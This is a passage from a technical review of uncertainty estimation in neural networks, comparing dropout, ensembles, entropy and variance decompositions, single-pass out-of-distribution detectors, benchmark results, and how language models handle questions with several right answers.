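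Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training is a form of variational inference for a deep Gaussian process. Their method works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout. It requires running the network several times per input, but these runs can happen in parallel.

In one demonstration, networks trained on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii had to predict values far beyond the data. The ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd, but the spread was wide enough to show that it was unreliable. The width of the spread also depended on the network's activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. For a network with a different activation function, the plot showed eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible.

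Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate, although epistemic uncertainty should. Suppose a network learns to predict a number that averages 10 in the data by adding up the outputs of 100 units, and dropout switches off each unit 10% of the time. Training to minimise the squared error gives each unit an output of about 0.11. The predictions then average 10, with a standard deviation of 0.33, whether the network has trained on a thousand measurements or a billion. Using 400 units would halve the spread without adding any knowledge.

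Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly argue that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and they find it more natural to regard dropout with a fixed rate as an ensemble whose members share weights. A defender of dropout could reply that engineers can tune the rate to the data, and that large networks are more flexible than this example. Kendall and Gal's distance-estimating network used dropout, and its epistemic variance fell as the training set grew. So the spread of dropout's predictions can follow missing knowledge, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

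### Splitting the entropy

For classifiers, the usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty relies on entropy. The entropy of a prediction, H, is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels. With two labels it is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The formula is

H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + I(prediction; weights)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, I, is the epistemic part. Mutual information measures how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which version of the model is right. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the average entropy counts as aleatoric because fixing one version removes the doubt about which is right, leaving only aleatoric uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used such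 a decomposition to choose informative new data in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

The table applies the formula to an ensemble of two networks, each giving the probability that a picture shows a face.

| Predictions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
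| 0.99 and 0.99, on an unfamiliar object | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If two networks predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing which network is right. If further data made the 0.9 network three times as plausible as the other, the epistemic part would fall to 0.41 bits, and at odds of 99 to 1 it would fall to 0.02. If both networks predict 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but learning which network is right would not reduce it.

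When both networks give a 0.99 probability of a face to an unfamiliar object that isn't one, the formula gives almost no uncertainty of either kind. It uses only the networks' predictions, and nothing in them shows that they are wrong. A monitor that relied on this measure would therefore miss any mistake that all the versions share. Researchers could apply the same formula to networks that predict whether activity is real or imagined, instead of what it represents, but it would miss shared mistakes there too.

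### When agreement means little

Young proved that training can produce these shared mistakes by making networks agree even where knowledge is missing. The proof uses a noisy version of the hidden-bit example. At input 1, the probability of a positive label is 0.9 if the hidden bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The data come only from input 0, so the bit cannot be inferred from them. An ideal Bayesian ensemble would contain equal numbers of networks predicting 0.9 and 0.1 at input 1, and its epistemic uncertainty there would be 0.53 bits, as in the top row of the table.

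Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated cases in which the hidden bit varied. The best single forecast in this situation is 0.5, and every network learned to give it. As the networks approached that forecast, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53. The ensemble's output then matched the middle row of the table, where almost all the uncertainty is classed as aleatoric.

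This result applies to networks that learn from many tasks at once, such as models that pick up a new task from examples in their input. An ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset is closer to another case that Young analysed, in which many different weights fit the data perfectly. For linear models, the variance of the predictions at a new input is then proportional to the square of the typical size of the random starting weights. Doubling that size makes the apparent epistemic variance four times as large, with the same data. Real ensembles fall between these two extremes, so their spread may still be a useful warning, but the theorems show that an engineer can't read its size as an amount of missing knowledge.

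*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that bootstrap sampling can't produce uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. If an agent has received no reward for anything it has tried, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and every network may learn to predict zero everywhere. As a partial remedy, the paper adds to each ensemble member a second network with random weights that never change. Training teaches the trainable network to cancel the fixed one where there are data. Elsewhere the fixed network's contribution can remain, so the members continue to disagree. The size of the disagreement still depends on the random networks the engineer chose, but this is an explicit prior assumption rather than a side effect of how the networks were initialized.

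### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues show that the entropy formula lacks several properties they say a measure of uncertainty should have. This objection is more basic and would apply even to a perfect Bayesian network.

One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the model knows nothing. Suppose every probability of a face between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. The formula, which uses mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 of aleatoric. Now suppose only two possibilities remain, both equally plausible: the picture certainly shows a face, or it certainly doesn't. The model seems to know more because it has ruled out everything in between, yet epistemic uncertainty rises to its maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude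 that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that these properties are constraints on modelling choices, and that no measure has to satisfy all of them. There is a good case for their reply here. When the only possibilities are certain answers, finding out which is right would settle the label completely, so it is reasonable to call the whole bit of uncertainty epistemic. When every probability is possible, finding out the true one would still leave an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. Mutual information correctly measures what the missing knowledge would reveal about the label, but is a poor measure of how little the model knows about the probability itself.

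Epistemic uncertainty should also depend on how widely the plausible probabilities spread, not on where they lie. But mutual information rises when the range moves from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, even though the width stays the same. Wimmer and colleagues report values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, which agree with Alamri and colleagues' figures, so the increase is real but small in this example.

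Variance avoids this effect. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each label as a yes-or-no question and splits the variance of the answer:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

For predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, this version gives 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Moving all the predictions by the same amount leaves the epistemic part unchanged. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer this version and write that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. But it doesn't solve the problem of complete ignorance. If every probability is equally plausible, the epistemic variance is 0.083, well below the 0.25 for predictions split evenly between 0 and 1. Two predictions of 0.99 again give an epistemic part of zero.

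The experimental results in Wimmer and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on growing numbers of images. The aleatoric estimate fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, even though the images didn't become less noisy. They also trained both methods only on rectangles and then tested them on random polygons. Almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation, while both estimates rose with the ensemble, although the two methods used the same formula. A monitor designed to react to only one kind of uncertainty would therefore behave differently depending on which method the engineer chose.

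### What would more data remove?

A fall in the aleatoric estimate makes more sense if the terms in the formula are themselves estimates, as Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. For the earlier predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula estimates that unlimited data would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty and leave 0.47. That is correct if the true probability turns out to be 0.9. But if it is 0.5, the data would remove nothing and leave one bit, and if it is 0.99, the data would remove 0.92 bits. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it averages over the model's current predictions, which may be wrong, especially when the model has seen few examples.

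Researchers use "epistemic" both for uncertainty about a network's weights and for uncertainty about its predictions, but the two can differ. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the network's weights but none of its predictions. Someone could be completely unsure which of the two arrangements is right and still know exactly what the network should output.

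Their alternative defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, given the decision-maker's own beliefs. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a face has a probability of 0.9, the best guess is "face" and the uncertainty is 0.1. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical estimate, uncertainty becomes variance, and if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, it becomes entropy. So the choice between variance and entropy depends on what the prediction is for.

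Reducible uncertainty is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty the decision-maker expects to remain after seeing more data from a stated source. This definition handles the hidden-bit example well because the reducible amount depends on which input the new data come from. Under this definition, a prediction has no fixed epistemic part independent of what the system can observe next. The definition is also hard to apply because nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount instead.

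Mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label next, even though it is a rough estimate. In several of their experiments, it was worse than total entropy at predicting how far uncertainty would eventually fall, but it chose better training examples. They suggest that it is better at estimating how much the next example will reveal about the weights. This is more useful for choosing examples one at a time than knowing how far uncertainty would fall after infinitely many.

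### Proposals from 2026

Alamri and colleagues extend the decision-based view by showing that the entropy and variance formulas are the same identity under different penalties for error, and by adding a grounding term that measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. For two predictions of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.5, the disagreement is zero and the average entropy is 0.08 bits, but the grounding term is 0.92 bits, which reveals the confident error. Calculating the grounding term requires the true probability, which a deployed system doesn't have. The result is therefore most useful for explaining why no formula that uses only a model's own predictions can guarantee that they are right.

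They also point out that changes other than adding data can reduce uncertainty. In one experiment, they trained networks of different sizes on a problem with a curved boundary between two classes. Networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than they should have been, even after 20,000 examples. The extra uncertainty disappeared in larger networks, though an engineer who saw that more data didn't help would probably have called it aleatoric. With only 200 examples, large networks were overconfident, so more data could correctly make them less certain.

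Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and others defended the traditional distinction in 2026. Sale and others argued that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are meaningful once a researcher has stated what may change, such as the data, the inputs or the kind of model, and that the faults lie in particular formulas. The two sides are closer than they sound, since both make the distinction relative to a stated situation and differ mostly over whether the old words are still worth using.

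To reduce computation, Grünefeld and colleagues use a single model instead of building several versions of it. They calculate the gradient, which measures how much the model's prediction would change if its weights changed slightly. If all the weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, the epistemic variance is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The aleatoric variance is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Calculating both takes one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified network.

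The assumption about the weights is strong, but Grünefeld and colleagues argue that it does less harm than curvature measured on the wrong data. They compared their estimates with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior. On small artificial classification problems, the rank correlations for the epistemic part ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, where 1 means that both methods rank the inputs identically. The approach uses one run of one network to estimate what a range of models would predict, so it shares features with both uncertainty-aware models and single-pass detectors.

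Confident errors are still a problem. In a two-label classifier, the gradient of the probability equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the underlying score. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. The epistemic estimate scales with the square of the gradient, so for the same sensitivity of the score it is about 640 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. An unfamiliar object that gets a probability of 0.99 will produce a warning only if its score is exceptionally sensitive to the weights.

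## Do uncertainty-aware models beat single-pass detectors in tests?

Single-pass detectors score an input from the output or internal activity of one network. A bad score is a sign that the network may be wrong or the input unfamiliar. Unlike the gradient method, these detectors don't try to estimate what a range of plausible networks would predict. They use a fraction of the compute an ensemble needs, so an ensemble has to do clearly better to justify the extra compute.

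In most tests, a detector has to spot out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Kendall and Gal, for example, showed indoor scenes to a network trained on roads. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

### How single-pass detectors work

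The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability that the network gives to any label. If that probability is low, such as 0.4, the detector flags the input as suspicious. However, it misses an unfamiliar object when the network gives a wrong label a high probability.

Softmax is part of the problem because it uses only the differences between the network's scores. Scores of 10 and 0 for two labels give a top probability of 0.99995, and so do scores of 2 and −8. The energy score, which *SABRE* (2026) lists among the standard alternatives, is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores. This logarithm is about 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the energy score reflects the overall strength of the network's response.

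Other detectors use the layer just before the output, where the network describes each input with a list of numbers called features. To use the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer runs the training images through the network and calculates the average features for each label, along with how much the features vary around those averages. The squared distance of a new input with features f from a label's average μ is

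(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The detector's score is the distance to the nearest label's average. Suppose one feature of cat pictures has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent feature has a standard deviation of 10. A picture that lies 5 units from the cat average on the first feature is at a distance of 5, which is very unusual. If it lies 5 units away on the second feature instead, the distance is only 0.5.

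Deep deterministic uncertainty also uses the features, but it estimates their density, or how common such features were in training. It adds spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can magnify differences between inputs. In suitable networks, this also helps keep very different inputs from getting the same features. Training an ordinary classifier doesn't penalize this overlap if the inputs share a label.

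The last approach adds a small extra output, or head, that learns to predict the network's loss. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 (the negative logarithm of 0.9). If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The head learns which features tend to go with large losses. This doesn't require a theory of uncertainty, but the head can learn only from the kinds of mistakes that occur in its training data.

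### The ImageNet benchmark

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared nineteen methods, including these detectors, ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations. They tested eighteen on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, and all nineteen on CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

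Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions, which the entropy formula can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. An image that scored high on one part nearly always scored high on the other, so the second score added little information. A different formula gave similar results.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, which gives networks less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by comparing epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The true figure may be higher, because the human labels contain many ties, which tend to lower such correlations. But it would have to be much higher to explain correlations close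 to 1.

To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with an equal number of artificially corrupted ones and checked which scores could tell the two apart. The corruption cut the classifier's accuracy by 27%. Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method tuned on corrupted images of exactly this severity, and its lead disappeared when the researchers made the corruption one level stronger. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which relies on a very similar idea, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. This suggests that the tuning mattered more than measuring distance between features.

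The best of the twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions was a shallow ensemble, in which several output heads share one network. But it did well only with the best of fourteen ways of turning its predictions into a score. With the formula's epistemic part, the natural choice in theory, it did no better than an ordinary classifier.

Corrupted photographs also don't isolate epistemic uncertainty. Noise and blur make an image unfamiliar, but they also remove information, and Kendall and Gal class sensor noise as aleatoric. A detector that responded only to aleatoric uncertainty could therefore pass this test.

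To test the methods on aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether each score was higher for images that people labelled differently. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with human disagreement. Mahalanobis distance had almost no correlation with it, which makes it useful alongside a score that does. When the researchers paired it with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.15.

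One score followed human disagreement and the other detected corruption after tuning, so each was useful by itself. This matters because low correlation alone doesn't prove that two scores measure the right things, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the classifier's uncertainty. The two scores took little compute, yet they were more distinct than the two components of any ensemble's uncertainty. However, the engineer needed examples of the corruption in advance.

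Ensembles also had little advantage at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary classifier's on this task. Two methods that learn a distribution over probabilities directly did better, but they classified fewer images correctly. Mahalanobis distance did poorly, because a familiar-looking image can still be hard to label.

Results on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted results on ImageNet. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on the two datasets was 0.5 or less. Many papers on uncertainty test their methods only on small datasets like CIFAR-10, so the methods that perform best in those papers may not perform best on other datasets.

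### Unsure about the label, or about the source?

A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels is correct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a different question from whether an input comes from the same source as the training data, and that better scores can't remove the difference.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had needed only features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of them. It therefore represented dogs and cats almost identically, and no calculation on those features could recover the missing differences.

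Networks are also often uncertain about images from the source they were trained on. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label fits. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from pictures of unknown categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The network was as confident on unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance. Across fourteen networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

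Feature distances can also fail when the features contain the relevant difference, because they contain many irrelevant ones that can hide it. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the most informative directions in the feature space, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the detector will receive.

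Combining several scores may help. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that combining single-pass scores worked better than existing scores on both CIFAR and ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability helped with some networks and datasets, but not consistently. Both results can be right, since a combination can improve the average and still fail wherever all its parts fail, as with the dogs.

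There is a mathematical reason why knowing the familiar inputs is not enough. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score for this task is a likelihood ratio:

(probability of the input from the unfamiliar source) ÷ (probability of the input from the familiar source)

Suppose one kind of picture makes up 1% of both sources. Its ratio is 1, so seeing it gives no reason to suspect the unfamiliar source, but a density detector would flag it as rare. Another kind makes up 10% of the familiar source and 50% of the unfamiliar one. Its ratio is 5, but the detector would accept it as common. The monitor in the face-cell example could use the same kind of ratio to distinguish a face from noise because it had a model of what both produced.

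Li and colleagues therefore criticise single-pass detectors as much as ensembles. They also find that generative models, which learn how probable an image is, can be worse at detecting unfamiliar images when they fit the familiar ones better. Training a classifier with an extra "unknown" label worked only when the unknown examples resembled the unfamiliar images in the test. Very large networks with broad training did better, since they learn more features, but even the largest one tested confused some familiar and unfamiliar images.

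### Can more data make detection worse?

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be what identifies unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data from the familiar source, a model would become certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

They illustrated this with a network trained to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. They fixed its features in advance, trained only its last layer, and used a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's weights. As they added training data, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights. The Bayesian method therefore lost its advantage over the single-pass one, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to fall behind.

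A drop in uncertainty doesn't necessarily harm detection, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. Suppose a model multiplies a single feature x by a weight learned from n examples, with feature values of about 1 and a noise variance of 1. The epistemic variance of its prediction is roughly x²/n. A larger n reduces this variance by the same factor for every input, so the ranking doesn't change.

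| Training examples | Epistemic variance at x = 1 (familiar) | Epistemic variance at x = 5 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

Both variances fall a hundredfold, but the unfamiliar input's is still 25 times the familiar one's, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking could change if the score also included aleatoric uncertainty. If the noise varied between inputs by, say, 0.1, it would hide an epistemic variance of 0.0025 but not one of 0.25. Li and colleagues plot the maximum softmax probability, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in this way. A purely epistemic score might have ranked the inputs more reliably.

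When the same formula is extended to many features, x² becomes a squared distance that accounts for the spread of the training features, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. A Bayesian last layer and a single-pass feature detector can therefore compute almost the same thing, and both would miss a dog whose features match those of a cat.

Unlimited data doesn't remove epistemic uncertainty in every model. In Young's hidden-bit example, an ideal Bayesian model would stay unsure at input 1 however much data it had from input 0. But the members of a real ensemble can learn to agree at such inputs, so the problem that Li and colleagues describe can still arise in practice.

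Their basic distinction holds despite these objections. Even an ideal model can have no uncertainty about an input's label and still be uncertain about its source. The experiment on training data supports the distinction less strongly, because it tested only one layer of one network and used a score that didn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Why do some studies find separation?

Several more recent studies report separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but they define success and train their networks in different ways.

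In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used face images, each with ten people's votes on the expression shown. They trained five large networks separately and used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among the voters, compared with 0.59 for the epistemic part. When the researchers corrupted the images in various ways, the epistemic part detected the corruption with an average AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.587 for the aleatoric part.

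Each part was only slightly better at its intended task. This falls well short of what Mucsányi and colleagues were looking for, since two highly correlated scores could produce the same pattern. The close result on corrupted images also supports the suspicion that corruption raises both kinds of uncertainty.

Inoshita and Ueno nevertheless found a practical benefit. They wanted a system that rejects corrupted images but keeps ambiguous faces and reports them as ambiguous. With the threshold set to reject 70% of the corrupted images, the system kept 18% of the ambiguous faces when it used the epistemic score, compared with 9.8% when it used the maximum softmax probability of one network. Even with the epistemic score, it wrongly rejected more than four-fifths of the ambiguous faces.

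The ensemble also barely distinguished a second collection of face images from the first, with an AUROC of 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno interpret this as a strength, because the two collections were fairly similar. But the ensemble's accuracy was about 71% on the second collection and 86% on the first, so a warning would have been useful.

Training several networks independently seems to help. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested nineteen combinations of methods on three collections of medical images, in which four or five experts had outlined the same structures. Five ordinary networks trained from different starting weights had the best average rank on two collections and the second best on the third. Christensen and colleagues suggest that these networks reach different solutions, whereas dropout and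 similar methods produce variations on a single training run.

They again judged separation by comparing the two estimates, asking whether the epistemic one was better at detecting unfamiliar scans and the aleatoric one was better at predicting where experts disagreed. For most combinations, both were true. But the epistemic part was on average less than a fifth as large as the aleatoric part, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part alone.

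How a network acquired its features may matter too. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained the same type of Bayesian network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. A measure of how strongly label noise contaminated the epistemic estimate stayed below 0.05 when the network learned from scratch, but ranged from 0.74 to 1.97 when it started from pretrained features. Inoshita and Ueno similarly found that the epistemic estimate didn't respond to corruption when they kept the features fixed and varied only the last part of the network. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may have contributed to the high correlations they found there.

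Another approach is to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately instead of deriving both from the same predictions. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers with one head to predict the network's errors and another to predict disagreement among human labellers, with no shared trainable parts. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Some of this reduction came from an explicit penalty on correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.23 on the one dataset where they checked.

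The head that predicts errors is similar to the single-pass loss predictor, so this separation didn't require an ensemble, though it did require training on human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a related text classifier, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with human disagreement dropped from 0.785 to 0.356 without this training. The separation therefore comes largely from training each estimate on what it is meant to measure.

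Researchers don't always agree on which kind of uncertainty a score measures. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) computed two scores from a single pass through a network that tracked people in videos, and the correlation between them was only 0.048. The epistemic score combined three signs of unfamiliarity, such as having few similar examples nearby in the feature space. The aleatoric score was a Mahalanobis distance, which Mucsányi and colleagues proposed as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

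Kumar and colleagues reason that blur and obstruction push an image's features away from the average, and they count both as aleatoric. Mucsányi and colleagues counted corrupted images as unfamiliar, and so used them to test epistemic uncertainty. The two groups largely agree that the distance from the average rises when an image is degraded, but disagree about whether to call the result aleatoric or epistemic. The low correlation is also less surprising because Kumar and colleagues chose the weights in their epistemic score partly to reduce it.

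### What do the extra networks buy?

Ensembles usually do somewhat better than the simplest single-pass detector. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles were more accurate than a single network or Monte Carlo dropout, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and they better separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Dropout also helped on badly corrupted images, where it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 57.8% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 to 25 percentage points.

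Single-pass methods can match ensembles if engineers design them for the task. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes MoDEX, a single network that represents several "expert opinions" internally and needs only one run. After training on CIFAR-10, it was much better than an ensemble of five networks at detecting photographs of house numbers, and about as good at detecting pictures from a hundred other categories. The table shows these results beside those for face images, but the two studies use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

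| Study | Unfamiliar input | Five networks | One network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoshita and Ueno | Faces with the strongest corruption | 0.699 | 0.663 (maximum softmax probability) |
| Inoshita and Ueno | Faces, average over eleven corruptions | 0.588 | 0.547 (maximum softmax probability) |
| *Courtroom Analogy* | House numbers | 84.8 | 91.6 (MoDEX) |
| *Courtroom Analogy* | Pictures from a hundred other categories | 89.2 | 89.3 (MoDEX) |

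Feature distances don't always beat ensembles. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested detectors on brain signals recorded while people imagined moving. A detector based on the distance to the most similar training examples had an AUROC about 0.04 lower than deep ensembles and 0.09 lower than Monte Carlo dropout. None of the methods did well, though, and the best typical scores on the three datasets were 0.60, 0.69 and 0.74.

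Studies that favour ensembles often leave out the strongest single-pass detectors. Christensen and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance or the energy score, because these don't fit the entropy formula. Inoshita and Ueno trained a single network on the voters' full range of answers. It matched the ensemble at predicting disagreement but could barely detect corruption. They didn't pair it with a feature distance, the kind of combination Mucsányi and colleagues recommend.

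Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues argue that the standard formulas instead estimate regret, their term for how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one. Suppose 60% of people would call a picture a face, and a network gives that label a probability of 0.9. The best possible forecast, 0.6, would still leave 0.97 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, and the network's error adds 0.45 bits of regret. If the network had predicted 0.6, its regret would be zero, even if it had never been trained on such a picture.

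Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on pictures that many people had labelled, which allowed them to estimate the regret directly. Methods that ranked near the top for detecting unfamiliar inputs could rank near the bottom for identifying regret, and vice versa. The rankings were stable when the researchers repeated the training, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement. They also defend the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues criticised. If a network makes most of its errors on ambiguous pictures, its true aleatoric uncertainty and its true regret will be correlated, and good estimates of them should be too.

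This defence is reasonable for regret, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The evidence favours using two separately designed scores for that, rather than applying one formula to an ensemble. Ensembles may well be better at finding regret, but results on unfamiliar inputs can't show whether they are.

Another drawback of ensembles is that they need more computation. On the most badly corrupted faces, five networks scored 0.036 higher in AUROC than one network but used five times the computation. Inoshita and Ueno say that three networks would be enough for most uses, which would still triple the computation. If the only aim is to make fewer mistakes by declining to answer, they recommend the single network, whose maximum softmax probability did slightly better at this than the ensemble's epistemic score.

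Single-pass scores can save computation. Kumar and colleagues used such scores to decide when to pass an image from a small network to a larger one. The system used the larger network if the image looked clear but unfamiliar, and kept the small one if the image was too degraded for a larger network to help. This cut computation by about 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

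## Can language models tell missing knowledge, ambiguity and their own output apart?

A language model may vary its answers because it hasn't learned a fact or because several answers are right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions about diabetes. A good model should answer "insulin" every time when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, but it can reasonably name different medicines on different tries when asked which one to take for type 2 diabetes. Many methods measure a model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary, so they would rate the second question as more uncertain even if the model had learned both subjects equally well.

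Researchers can also test a language model's judgements about source by asking it which words in a conversation it produced, or by changing its internal activity and asking it whether anything is unusual.

### When several answers are right

To test the usual methods, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how probable each right answer should be. They took existing questions with several answers and counted how often each answer appeared in English Wikipedia together with the question's key words. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", heat appeared 31 times, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, so the target probabilities were 35%, 36% and 29%. They made one set of 468 questions and another of 2,553, and used trivia questions with one right answer for comparison.

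They defined a model's true epistemic uncertainty as the distance between its answer probabilities and the target, which Paplhám and colleagues call regret. The scores below are how often a method correctly ranked two questions by this distance, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six versions of small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers (468 questions) | Several right answers (2,553 questions) |
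|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy: how much the meaning of repeated answers varies | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble: mutual information across three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Second-order network: reads the model's activations before it answers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, some methods even ranked the questions backwards.

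Tomov and colleagues explain the drop mathematically. If only one answer is right, the distance depends only on the probability the model gives that answer. When no answer gets more than half the probability, neither does the right one, so the distance is at least 1 bit. Variable answers therefore always indicate a problem. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but a model that is accurate on average won't often be both consistent and wrong.

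This reasoning fails when several answers are right. According to the Wikipedia counts, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* should answer Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. A model that does this has an entropy of 0.91 bits and a distance of zero. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits but a distance of 1.29 bits. Entropy therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on a model's answer probabilities can avoid this problem, because the same probabilities can be perfect for one question and badly wrong for another.

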